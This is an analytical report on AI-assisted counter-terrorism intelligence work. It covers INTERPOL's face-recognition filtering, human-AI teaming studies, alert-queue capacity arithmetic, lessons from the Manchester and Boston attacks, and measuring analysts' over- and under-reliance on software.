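INTERPOL used software mainly as a filter in Operation Shams II. INTERPOL's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026) describes how 28 officers and experts from 11 countries met in Tunis from 1 to 5 June and extracted 108,076 images of faces from material that jihadist groups had published. AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) and AI-written scripts then automated parts of the collection and investigation. They removed duplicates and checked image quality, which left 6,362 unique, usable images, about 6% of the total.

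The organisers had good reason to automate this step. Looking through all 108,076 images at 30 seconds each would take about 900 of the 1,120 hours that a team of 28 can work in five eight-hour days.

The images then went to INTERPOL's face recognition system. INTERPOL's *Facial Recognition* explains that this software normally compares a face with those in its database and returns a list of the most similar ones. Trained officers examine the images by eye and record "potential candidate", "no candidate" or "inconclusive". They need to check because even a person who is not in the database will resemble someone who is. INTERPOL states that officers and analysts reviewed the AI output in Shams II, but does not say whether they looked at any of the 101,714 images that the software had removed, so it may have discarded a blurred but recognisable face without anyone noticing.

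allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026), which carries a Tunisian newspaper's report of the announcement, gives some of the results. The 126 identifications were a running total, with several thousand images still to process. The matches added to existing intelligence about the people identified, including their possible locations and social networks, so at least some of them were already known to the authorities. Some countries have used leads from the operation in legal proceedings, and one case concerns two men who were already in detention.

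The ratio of 126 to 6,362, about 2%, is not an accuracy rate, because INTERPOL's Baghdad bureau supplied hundreds of further images, several images may show the same person, and the system can identify only people whose faces it has on file. Measuring precision would require the number of matches that officers accepted and the number of those that later proved right. INTERPOL has published neither figure, nor the number of wrong matches that its officers rejected. It also has not explained how they decided what each person was doing in the footage, though a face in a jihadist video may belong to a captive or a bystander. Any mistake could spread, because INTERPOL is adding the results to databases that police in many countries use.

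### What intelligence analysts ask for

Nobody has published what the officers in Tunis thought of their software, but researchers have put similar questions to people who do intelligence work. *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, a study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, drew on interviews with people involved in national security. According to UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology, the study found that machine learning could help analysts sift and prioritise large amounts of data, but that explanations of how it works tended to concentrate on the mathematics. The institute recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies. It also recommended that developers fit software into the tools analysts already use and involve analysts in testing prototypes. UKAuthority does not give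 the number of people interviewed, and the recommendations rest on what interviewees considered helpful, which may differ from what makes their assessments more accurate.

For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six British defence intelligence analysts, whose specialities included terrorist groups, shipping and cyber threats. They asked each analyst to go through a memorable task from start to finish. The analysts had learned what was normal in their field by regularly reading routine reports, and they used that knowledge to notice when something was odd. Hepenstal and colleagues warn that a program that extracted names and places from those reports would save time now but could leave analysts less able to recognise a new threat later. They suggest that such a program should display its results in a way that still teaches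 analysts about the subject.

The analysts also worked with large gaps in their information and often had to decide what to collect next. Software that treats the available data as complete therefore suits them poorly. Software that gives an answer without its reasoning does too, because the analyst cannot tell which lines of inquiry it has already covered. These are plausible design rules, but the sample was very small, one researcher did all the coding, and nobody tested whether analysts who read fewer reports do worse.

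Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022), in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, worked with professional analysts to build a tool called CISpaces. They argue that existing software helps people collect data or assess finished hypotheses, but offers little help with the stage in between, when analysts fit conflicting evidence into possible explanations. CISpaces lets analysts lay out the arguments for and against an explanation and trace the source of each piece of evidence. It also combines reports from the public, allowing for their uneven reliability. With the chemical order, an analyst could weigh the pool-cleaning business against the old investigation and see that the link between them depended on one phone number.

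Analysts compared CISpaces with the software they already used, and the results suggested that they intended to adopt it. They complained mainly that it did not work with the formats their organisations used to receive and deliver information, a similar problem to one the Turing Institute had found. But Toniolo and colleagues were evaluating their own prototype, and they used a standard method for predicting whether people will adopt a technology. The results are better evidence of whether analysts liked CISpaces than of whether they reached the right answer more often.

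### Do people and software do better together?

Experiments in which researchers know the right answer can measure the effect on performance directly. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 such experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever was better alone, people or AI.

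Whether combining people and AI improved results depended on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses came in decision tasks, while working together improved results in content creation. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss compared with whichever was better, the people or the AI.

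In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, which yielded 1,955 comparisons. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI still fell short of the better of the two working alone, by 0.35.

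*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which simply giving doctors access to the language model GPT-4 barely improved their diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who used the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for doctors without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

The finding suggests that a person who approves every alert is not automatically a safeguard, and may even make decisions worse. Removing analysts wherever software scores higher would still be rash, because the experiments varied so widely that their average predicts little about any particular job. An analyst may also be able to phone a foreign agency or learn something that is in no database. And a centre would need many past cases with known answers to find out whether its software is better.

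Vaccaro and colleagues also found that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That favours dividing the work by function, as in Shams II, over having both judge every alert. The evidence is weak, though, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding is also about average performance, and a centre that fears one catastrophic miss might reasonably accept a worse average in return for a second, independent look at its most serious cases.

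### Language models and agents at work

Cyber security centres offer the closest public comparison for language models, since their analysts also work through many false alerts. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for routine work such as writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents because the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the organisation. Some of the interviews date from early 2025, so they may reflect the limits of much weaker models. As practitioners handed more work to the models, they worried less about false alerts and more about attacks that everyone would miss because they had relied on the software. That concern could remain even as the models improve.

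*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of language-model tools in a multinational company's security centre. Two doctoral students spent six months there building the tools with 18 analysts, managers and members of related teams. One tool wrote database searches. Its first version was disruptive because it filled in generic or invented values, but it improved after the students let analysts paste in the relevant logs and added examples from their daily work. Another tool drafted reports on the causes of an incident. It was instructed to write "Not available in provided data" rather than guess when a detail was missing.

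The analysts treated the models' output as a provisional idea to check. They said the tools saved time, and some were still using them after the students had left. A new recruit reported starting every investigation with the incident tool and thought it could help train others. Hepenstal and colleagues' interviews suggest a reason for caution, since a beginner who always starts from the software's account may never learn to form their own. However, in an experiment that Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, 58 people, many of them not experts, looked for fraudulent emails or network intrusions with help from a language model, and some of their improvement lasted when they went on to work alone. That is encouraging, but it does not show what happens after years of such help. Hahn and colleagues studied only one company, using small models, and did not measure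 whether investigations became more accurate.

Two studies point to a similar division of work. In one, 45 analysts used GPT-4 over ten months, mainly to explain commands and data and seldom to make decisions for them. In the other, 18 analysts worked on summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while those that analysts and the model wrote together were more readable and consistent and took less effort.

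Agents raise another problem because they can collect information as well as analyse it. A third tool in Hahn and colleagues' study looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security system. It needed to query the company's internal systems by itself, but the team that governed AI use had not approved this, so analysts kept feeding it data by hand and gained much less from it. Counter-terrorism centres face a stricter version of this limit. If an agent follows a phone number from one database into another, it has searched for information about a person, and the law may require someone to justify that search beforehand. A centre therefore has to decide which searches an agent may make by itself and record each one.

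### Choosing what to read and what to collect

A British project called AiTASHA is trying to automate a narrower part of the work, with software that recommends which existing data an analyst should review first and which new data would be most useful to collect. *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*, from the government's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes a two-year, £1.25 million programme. The Alan Turing Institute leads a group of universities that work with defence and national security agencies. Cardiff University's *New research consortium will use AI to support and enhance intelligence analysis* (2025) says the money funds four postdoctoral researchers and that the software should complement analysts, not replace them. According to the University of Warwick's *New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts*, the team wants to build experts'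 judgements into its statistical models. That could help where there are too few past attacks to learn from, though the models would also inherit the experts' blind spots.

The announcements set out aims but no results. Another British study, CREST's *Risk Assessment and Human-AI Teaming*, uses interviews and workshops to examine AI in counter-terrorism risk assessment specifically, but it has no published outputs yet.

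AiTASHA's two kinds of recommendation carry different risks. Advice about what to collect could lead to more intrusion into someone's life, so an analyst would need to see why the new data was worth it. Advice about what to read first can in effect filter out reports, even though the analyst remains free to read them all. An analyst who has time for 50 reports out of 1,000 will probably never open the one that the software ranked 900th.

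## Managing the alert queue and preventing alert fatigue

Even after software has filtered and ranked the alerts, analysts may have more than they can examine. Suppose a centre receives 600 alerts a day and each takes 12 minutes to examine, for a total of 120 hours of work. Fourteen analysts working 8 hours each supply 112 hours, enough for 560 alerts. The other 40 go unexamined each day, creating a backlog of 1,200 after 30 days.

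The gap is only about 7%, so small changes in the assumptions greatly affect the backlog. If breaks, handovers and meetings leave each analyst 6.5 hours a day for alerts, the team can examine only 455 alerts a day, and the backlog reaches 4,350 after 30 days. With the original hours, cutting the time spent on each alert from 12 minutes to 11.2 prevents any backlog. Analysts under pressure can easily save those 48 seconds by skipping a check, so a manager who watches only the backlog may think the problem is solved when analysts are rushing their work.

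### Ranking, merging, raising the threshold and adding staff

When analysts can't keep up with incoming alerts, the order in which they review them determines which ones are delayed or missed. If they always take the oldest first, they eventually reach every alert, but each new one waits behind the whole backlog. That wait is about two days after a month of falling behind and more than six days after three months. If they take the newest first, they review most alerts promptly but may never reach the rest.

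Ranking puts the most probable threats first. Analysts still examine the same number of alerts, but the 40 they leave unexamined each day are those ranked least likely to be genuine. Suppose that 6 of the 600 daily alerts are genuine. If analysts skipped 40 at random, they would miss an average of 0.4 genuine alerts a day, or 12 in 30 days. If the ranking is good enough that the bottom 40 are only a tenth as likely as the average alert to be genuine, analysts would miss an average of 1.2 in 30 days.

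If 60 of the alerts repeat others, perhaps because a traveller changed a booking, merging the duplicates cuts the workload to 108 hours. But software can mistakenly merge alerts about two people who share a name, which hides one of them. Analysts also need to see how many alerts went into each merged one, since reports about a person from several independent sources are stronger evidence than a single report.

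Raising the threshold to remove the 60 lowest-scoring alerts saves the same 12 hours, and removes mostly the same alerts that ranking would leave until last. But on a quiet day with 500 alerts, analysts working down a ranked list would reach the bottom, whereas a higher threshold would still discard the lowest-scoring ones. Ranking also leaves a list of the alerts that nobody examined.

| Change | Hours needed | Hours available | Alerts unexamined per day |
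|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 112 | 40 |
| Rank the alerts | 120 | 112 | 40, mostly the weakest |
| Merge 60 duplicates | 108 | 112 | 0 |
| Raise the threshold to remove 60 | 108 | 112 | 0 in the queue, but 60 never reach it |
| Add one analyst | 120 | 120 | 0 on an average day |
| Add two analysts | 120 | 128 | 0, with 8 hours spare |

A fifteenth analyst supplies exactly the missing 8 hours. Covering that position every day of the year takes about 1.7 employees, if each works five days a week and is away for eight weeks a year. Even then, the queue will grow on busy days, because analysts cannot use spare time from a quiet day on a busy one.

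Queueing theory describes how quickly this gets worse. In the simplest textbook case, one analyst handles alerts that arrive at random and take randomly varying times. If *ρ* is the share of the analyst's time that the work requires, the average number of alerts waiting or in progress is

*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*).

In a simple queueing model, an analyst who is busy 80% of the time has an average of 4 alerts waiting or in progress. The average rises to 19 at 95%, and at 100% the queue grows without limit. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits, but these also lengthen sharply as the team approaches full capacity. A centre that plans to keep every analyst fully occupied should therefore expect delays.

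### Telling fatigue from overload

Alerts can go unexamined because there are too many for analysts to review. In the example, 40 a day would go unexamined even if every analyst were rested and careful. This overload needs a different remedy from three other problems that people often group together as fatigue.

The vigilance decrement is the fall in attention during a long watch. It can affect someone monitoring a perfectly reliable system, and breaks or a change of task should help. The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to discount an alarm that has often been false. A break will not cure it, because the analyst will still remember that the alarm is often false. Alert fatigue is a broader decline in attention and response, caused by the number of alerts and how often they are false.

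| Problem | Likely sign in a centre's records |
|---|---|
| Overload | More unexamined alerts on busy days, with no change in the care taken over the rest |
| Vigilance decrement | More misses late in a shift, across all types of alert, with recovery after rest |
| Cry-wolf effect | Slow responses and quick dismissals for one type of alert, even early in a shift |
| Alert fatigue | Shorter checks and copied explanations across many types of alert, even on quiet days |

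These signs are inferences from the definitions, and several problems can occur together. Ordinary records show speed better than accuracy, because counting missed threats requires cases with known answers. As a rough test, if analysts take longer over each alert on quiet days, they were probably short of time on busy ones. If they still close alerts in two minutes, more staff alone may not help.

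Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, propose measuring alert fatigue with three quantities: the share of alerts that receive no decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and the loss of accuracy since the start of a shift. They define fatigue as present when at least one of these exceeds a limit that suits the centre. All three are worth recording, but they do not identify the cause. The centre in the example could exceed the first limit because it is one analyst short, and a loss of accuracy during a shift could be a vigilance decrement.

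The cry-wolf effect is partly reasonable. If one in 10 alerts from one rule is genuine, and one in 1,000 from another, analysts should spend less time on the second rule's alerts. The danger is that they stop looking at them altogether. An analyst who handled 40 of these alerts a day would see a genuine one about every 25 working days, and might not recognise it. Hospitals have the same problem. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid and staff became measurably slower to respond to real events.

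### What cyber security centres have found

Most of the public evidence on alert volume comes from cyber security. Yang, Iyer and Wang analysed 115 million network alerts from a real operations centre between 2018 and 2022, when it recorded 11 successful attacks. That is about 79,000 alerts a day and 10 million for each successful attack. If each alert took 12 minutes to review, a day's alerts would occupy nearly 2,000 analysts. According to Ndichu and colleagues, only about 0.01% of the daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

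A genuine attack also takes far longer to handle than the average alert. Yang (2024), in slides on the same study, reports that an attack usually occupied more than one analyst and that analysis afterwards took 53.2 days on average. Planning around the 12-minute average can therefore be misleading. In the example, one serious case that takes two analysts away from the queue cuts capacity to 480 alerts a day and triples the daily shortfall to 120, so the backlog grows fastest just after the centre has found a genuine attack.

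*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of analysts' views of the alarms they handle, helps explain why they dismiss so many. Many alarms had harmless local explanations, such as the normal behaviour of an organisation's own systems, and analysts learned to ignore the types they could explain that way. In such cases the software may have detected exactly what its rule described, so a more accurate detector would not help the analyst, who needs to know what is normal for that organisation. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that alarms which analysts can interpret would reduce burnout and help them react promptly. The study is qualitative, so the 99% in its title is not a measured error rate.

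Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity or rely too heavily on the software's severity score instead of examining every alert. Each shortcut creates an unofficial threshold that an attacker can learn and stay below. Their survey covers 119 publications, 87 of them core studies of alert screening or similar tools, but only a few of those tested a tool in a working centre. Most of the rest used public datasets, simulations or limited data, so a large reduction in alerts on a benchmark is weak evidence that a real team will miss fewer attacks.

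*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tests software meant to shorten the examination of each alert. The software learns which information people consulted in earlier investigations and suggests what to look at for a new alert. It shows evidence for and against each type of intrusion without recommending an answer. Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified alerts with and without the software. Their accuracy was 21.1% higher with it, and they took 24% less time. A single set of suggestions at the start worked best, while results were mixed when people and software exchanged suggestions over several rounds.

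A 24% saving would cut the 12 minutes in the example to about 9, and the daily workload from 120 hours to 91. That would help more than adding three analysts. But experienced analysts may save less time because they may already know where to look, and the software learned from simulated analysts because records of real ones are scarce. A centre should measure its own saving before it reduces staff based on this result.

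Some of these findings may not transfer to counter-terrorism. A cyber analyst can often check a computer's logs within minutes, while a counter-terrorism analyst may wait days for a foreign agency to reply. A cyber centre can suppress alerts from a nightly backup program, but suppressing alerts about a route or a type of payment could hide a plotter, and leaving them on could mean repeated checks on one community. Alert volumes also differ. Some counter-terrorism searches produce only short lists, though even those alerts can wait for months.

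### Manchester: the flag and the late report

One example of such a wait is the case of Salman Abedi, the Manchester Arena bomber, whom MI5's search of its closed files picked out before his attack. *Manchester Arena Inquiry Volume 3* (Saunders, 2023), the public inquiry's report, describes two linked processes, CLEMATIS and DAFFODIL, that MI5 used to find risk among closed subjects of interest. CLEMATIS used data analysis to flag people whose circumstances met one of several predetermined triggers. A team then reviewed each person individually and considered whether to refer the case to DAFFODIL for further inquiries.

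MI5 closed Abedi's file in July 2014, then reopened and closed it again on a single day in October 2015. On 3 March 2017 staff noted that CLEMATIS had flagged him. They made further checks and arranged a meeting for 31 May, 89 days after the flag. Abedi attacked on 22 May, killing 22 people.

Anderson wrote in 2017 that the process could have led to further action if MI5 had completed it in time. Saunders, who heard evidence directly from the officers involved, concluded that it was not a missed opportunity. The meeting might not have referred Abedi at all, and investigators had already considered all the information DAFFODIL had, so it would only have given them a "fresh pair of eyes". These views are compatible, since further action was possible even if it was unlikely to stop the attack. Saunders still thought that CLEMATIS had correctly flagged Abedi, and he encouraged MI5 to invest more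 in this kind of analysis.

The length of the list is less clear. Anderson described a small number of people who merited further examination, whereas Saunders says that CLEMATIS flagged a significant number. They may have counted at different stages. The length matters because a wait of 89 days is easier to understand if the list had hundreds of people on it than if it had ten.

An MI5 officer caused the delay that Saunders criticised most. In the months before the attack, MI5 received two pieces of intelligence about Abedi. The contents of both remain secret. That officer, the first to assess the second piece, thought it might concern an urgent threat, but did not discuss it with colleagues straight away or write a report the same day. Two colleagues acted promptly once they had the report, but by then MI5 had lost the chance to take a potentially important investigative step.

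That step might have led MI5 to treat Abedi's return from Libya on 18 May as extremely serious, and officers might then have followed him to the car where he kept his explosives. Saunders could not say whether they would have stopped him, but he found a real possibility that MI5 would have obtained intelligence that could have helped officers do so. MI5's corporate witness defended the timing of the report, but Saunders rejected that defence. A rule that covered only software alerts would not have applied to the more important delay in this case.

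Saunders examined the main decisions about Abedi and found none in which pressure on resources had caused a missed opportunity. However, an officer in MI5's North West team told the inquiry that the team had been "struggling to cope" in 2017 and had difficulty finding time for new leads or intelligence on closed subjects. The officer had warned a manager that something would inevitably happen.

Saunders did see a possible indirect effect. MI5 could not investigate everyone who returned from Libya, so it set criteria for which travellers deserved attention. One officer felt "slightly uncomfortable" applying them, while a senior colleague found a clear policy a "relief". Saunders judged the threshold too high and too crude, and thought pressure on resources was at least one reason for it. A high threshold can therefore make a queue manageable by excluding relevant people, who will not appear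 in the records as a backlog.

MI5's internal review also found that the service could have requested an alert for Abedi's return after he travelled to Libya in April 2017. An alert might have allowed police to question and search him at the airport. Saunders thought a stop had a low but not negligible chance of disrupting the attack.

### Boston: a travel alert that changed nothing

Such a travel alert did exist for Tamerlan Tsarnaev, one of the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon. In March 2011 Russia's security service told the FBI that he was preparing to travel to Russia to join underground groups. An FBI agent in Boston searched databases, interviewed him and his parents, and asked a CBP officer to enter a record in the border database, TECS. The record had his correct name and date of birth. It was meant to give notice of his travel and included an instruction for border staff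 to inspect him more closely. The FBI found no link to terrorism and closed its assessment on 24 June.

That autumn the Russians sent much the same information to the CIA, which led to an entry on the terrorist watchlist. The entry spelled the name "Tsarnayev" and gave two wrong dates of birth. It produced four more records in TECS, the border database, which now contained five records about one man, and only the first described him correctly.

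On 21 January 2012 Tsarnaev flew from New York to Moscow. The system had alerted the CBP officer in Boston before the flight, and he opened the record the day the alert arrived. He usually told the FBI agent about alerts by email, in person or with a sticky note. Government reviewers later found no email, and neither man could remember a conversation, though the reviewers thought the officer had most likely passed the news on. CBP at the New York airport had also identified Tsarnaev as a passenger of possible interest, but other passengers ranked higher that evening, so nobody there reviewed his record or inspected him before he left. A border officer cannot leave a low-ranked passenger until the next morning, as an analyst can with a report, because the flight will have gone.

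In March the correct record's display period ended, so border staff at the first inspection desk would no longer see it. The officer in Boston opened it three days later, but neither he nor the agent recalled discussing whether to extend the display. When Tsarnaev returned on 17 July, the officer at the desk scanned his residence card, took his fingerprints and admitted him. The correct record still existed, and the officer in Boston opened it again a few hours after the plane landed. Good Morning America, summarising a congressional report, said that the correctly spelled alert had expired and only the misspelled one remained, which describes only what happened at the desk.

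Nine months later the brothers' bombs killed three people and injured about 260. FBI officials disagreed about whether news of the trip would have mattered. The agent said he would have done nothing differently, because the assessment was closed and he had already asked Russia for more information. His supervisor, who had not known about the trip, said he would probably have reopened the assessment and interviewed Tsarnaev, and a more senior official thought the news would have "changed everything".

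All of them were speaking after the bombing, when it was easy to see that the trip mattered. But according to the original warning, Tsarnaev planned to go to Russia, and the alert showed that he was going. Anyone who read the two together should have had a reason to look again. It was natural to tell the agent who had closed the case, though that agent was perhaps the least likely to reconsider it.

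### Rules for working through the queue

These two failures suggest the working rules below. The rules are reasonable precautions, but two cases cannot show how often the same habits do no harm. The figures in the rules are invented for the centre that receives 600 alerts a day.

Each alert needs a deadline based on its severity. A centre might allow one hour for a possible imminent attack, until the end of the shift for a credible but less urgent lead, and seven days for everything else. Analysts should have to decide what to do about the alert by the deadline, not just open it. Saunders later applied similar standards, saying that the MI5 officer should have reported the same day. He also criticised police who downloaded the contents of a terrorist prisoner's illicit phone on 3 March 2017 but did not seek its billing data until 4 May. He said they should have had the data within a month,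 although in this case the delay made no difference.

When a deadline passes, the software should send the alert to a supervisor. It should never close the alert or remove it from view, as happened with Tsarnaev's record at the inspection desk. If the team cannot examine the weakest alerts within seven days, the supervisor can close them unexamined. The supervisor should record how many were closed this way and keep them for later sampling.

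Deadlines encourage people to exaggerate severity. If 30 of the 600 alerts are urgent, they need 6 hours of work. If fear of blame leads staff to mark 240 as urgent, those alerts need 48 hours, and the original 30 are hard to find among them. Saunders warned MI5 and the police not to respond to the Manchester attack by treating every possible risk as a priority, because that would take staff away from where they could do most good.

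Every alert also needs an owner, a named person on duty who must decide what happens to it or hand it to someone who accepts it. MI5 gives each active subject of interest a lead investigator. Abedi fell outside that system for part of 2015 and 2016, when investigators treated him as a subject of interest in another case without formally opening his file. They therefore never had to close the file, and so did not do the risk assessment that closure requires. Saunders thought formally closing it would also have prompted them to consider referring him to Prevent, the government's programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism.

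An alert on a closed case should have a second owner besides the person who closed it. The supervisor who was not copied into Tsarnaev's travel alert said that he would probably have acted on it. CBP now requires its officers to notify the FBI agent by email, which leaves a record but does not bring in a second person. Software should assign routine alerts, because if assigning and accepting each one takes a minute, 600 alerts a day take 10 hours, more than one analyst's shift.

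Analysts should record why they close an alert. The Boston reviewers had to infer from database logs what an officer had probably done. In Manchester, police and MI5 disagreed about whether the police had passed on messages between Abedi and a convicted terrorist, and neither organisation had a record. Saunders concluded that the police had probably not passed them on. A useful entry would include what the analyst checked, which fact settled the matter and what would justify reopening the alert, which in Tsarnaev's case could have been travel to Russia.

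Analysts' written reasons can be a poor guide to the quality of their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that cyber security analysts often identified true threats correctly but struggled to give accurate reasons based on the evidence. A manager who judges analysts only by their explanations may therefore reward the wrong people. Standard procedures do not fully solve this, because the written guides for first-line cyber analysts can be out of date or too general to be useful (Kersten, 2023).

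Recording a reason for closing each alert also takes analysts' time. One extra minute per alert would reduce the number the team can examine each day from 560 to about 517, raising the daily shortfall from 40 to 83. It makes sense for analysts to write a full explanation when they close a serious alert and to pick a reason from a short list for the rest. If they pick the same reason nearly every time, managers should find out whether the rule behind those alerts is poor or the analysts have stopped checking.

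Finally, the centre should decide in advance when to call for more staff. If 40 alerts a day go unexamined, the backlog would take 14 days to reach 560 alerts, a full day's work for the team. Waiting that long would be too slow, so the centre might call for more staff when any urgent alert misses its deadline, or after five consecutive days on which more alerts arrive than analysts can examine. Clearing 560 old alerts within a week while keeping up with new ones would take three extra analysts.

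MI5 frees investigators for other work by suspending lower-risk investigations, a formal decision that involves senior managers. It suspended its investigation of the London Bridge attacker Khuram Butt in early 2016, after the Bataclan attack in Paris, and again in March 2017. Anderson explains that nobody regularly reviews new intelligence connected with an investigation while it is suspended. Moving staff to shorten one queue therefore leaves another without regular review, and managers should set a date for returning to the suspended work.

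Software can respond to overload faster than a staffing plan can, by raising the alert threshold. Conklin and colleagues propose a version of this for submarine crews, using signs such as nearby traffic to estimate how busy the operator is. Because the crew may be busiest when an intrusion would do most damage, the design raises the threshold only for low-value alerts and lowers it when the vessel is more exposed to attack. It also keeps every alert that the software handles alone and sends the operator some of them for review. The design has no experimental results yet. A counter-terrorism centre has a similar problem after an attack, when reports flood in and the danger of another attack may be highest. Plotters could also send false reports to keep analysts busy, so the number of alerts alone should not raise the threshold.

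## Checking an alert without over-relying on the software

Once an alert reaches the front of the queue, an analyst has to decide whether it is genuine. The analyst can go wrong by accepting a false alert or rejecting a real one. Researchers have studied both errors, but rarely with counter-terrorism analysts. The experiments below tested passport officers, airport screeners, military cadets and members of the public, and the police figures come mostly from ordinary crime. CREST's *Responsible AI in Security and Elicitation (RAISE)* project will simulate security work by people and AI together, but it has no results yet.

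### The order of the checks

In the case of the man whose chemical order raised an alert because his phone number appears in a closed MI5 file, the analyst begins with the raw material: the supplier's report, the phone records and the original entries in the old file. They write down a first judgement, such as "probably a different man, 70% sure", and only then open the software's score, summary and recommendation.

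Next, analysts look for evidence against the software's output. If it has matched the buyer to the former suspect by phone number, they might ask the phone company when it last reassigned the number. If it recommends closing the alert because the buyer cleans swimming pools, they might check whether his business existed before the order. Looking for supporting evidence is less useful, because checking a matching phone number again only shows that it still matches.

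When a mistake could send armed police to confront an innocent person or fail to stop an attacker, a colleague examines the same material without knowing the first analyst's conclusion. Finally, the analyst records the decision, the fact that settled it, and whether the software's output changed their mind.

In the invented centre that receives 600 alerts a day, examining an alert took 12 minutes. With the extra steps, the time might divide up like this:

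| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Examine the raw material | 6 minutes |
| Record a first judgement | 30 seconds |
| Read the software's output | 1 minute |
| Look for evidence against it | 5 minutes |
| Have a colleague examine the alert (serious alerts only) | 10 minutes of the colleague's time |
| Record the reason | 30 seconds from a list, or 3 minutes in full |

The two short records add a minute to each ordinary alert. If 30 of the 600 alerts also need a colleague and a full written reason, those 30 take another 6.25 hours in total. The fourteen analysts could then examine about 488 alerts a day instead of 560, and covering all 600 would take about 17 analysts instead of 15. A centre with fewer than 17 should reserve the full procedure for serious alerts. For the rest, analysts can stop as soon as one fact settles the matter, such as a date of birth that rules out the match.

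Hiding the software's output until the analyst has made a first judgement only partly works, because the analyst knows that the software flagged everything in the queue. The centre could mix in some cases that the software did not flag, so that a place in the queue no longer counts as evidence. Each added case takes about 12 more minutes.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

Suppose a centre gives an analyst 1,000 test alerts with known answers. The software labels each one genuine or harmless, and 900 of the labels are correct.

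| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst accepts its judgement | 870 | 60 | 930 |
| Analyst rejects its judgement | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the analyst accepts, here 60 in 100, or 60%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that the analyst rejects, here 30 in 900, or 3.3%. Together the analyst and the software are right 910 times out of 1,000, an accuracy of 91%. That accuracy is less reassuring than it looks, because the analyst caught only 40% of the errors and would have scored 90% by accepting every output unread.

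Writing *a* for the software's accuracy, *o* for the over-reliance rate and *u* for the under-reliance rate,

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

The analyst improves on the software only if they correct more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) > *au*. In this example, they correct 40 errors and introduce 30. If the software were right 990 times in 1,000 and the analyst kept the same habits, they would correct 4 errors and introduce 33, giving a team accuracy of about 96%, compared with 99% for the software alone.

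Neither rate distinguishes between types of error. Suppose the software made 100 errors, judging 95 harmless people to be threats and 5 threats to be harmless. An analyst could catch 40 of the 95 and none of the 5 and still have an over-reliance rate of 60%. A centre therefore needs to calculate both rates separately for each type of error.

The over-reliance rate also includes mistakes that the analyst would have made alone. If the analyst had already reached the wrong conclusion on 35 of the 60 alerts before seeing the output, the software misled them on at most 25. The centre can identify these earlier mistakes only if the analyst records a first judgement.

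People have died both when operators trusted an automated system that was wrong and when they rejected one that was right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile systems contributed to three deaths. An automated aid made an error, and the standard practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

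### People checking faces

INTERPOL's officers in Operation Shams II had to check lists of similar faces that software had picked out. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people do this with real Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, commercial software picked the most similar faces from a database of more than a million, and participants saw eight of them. In half of the lists, one of the eight was an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or say it was absent.

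The 24 passport staff who reviewed such lists in their daily work and 48 untrained people were both right 48% of the time. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50% but caught no frauds. Seven specialist examiners scored 69%. They picked the wrong face less often than the other groups but missed the right one just as often.

Time pressure cannot explain all of this, because in an earlier round without a time limit, students were right about 45% of the lists for adults and 39% of those for children. A better explanation is that the software had searched a huge database for lookalikes, so the wrong faces on the list were unusually similar to the right one. The photographs of adults were also almost ten years apart on average.

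The software in that study is outdated, and a current system is more likely to list the right person. But it may also fill the rest of the list with closer lookalikes, and nothing suggests that people have become better at telling lookalikes apart. It is therefore hard to judge the accuracy of INTERPOL's identifications without knowing the error rate of its human check.

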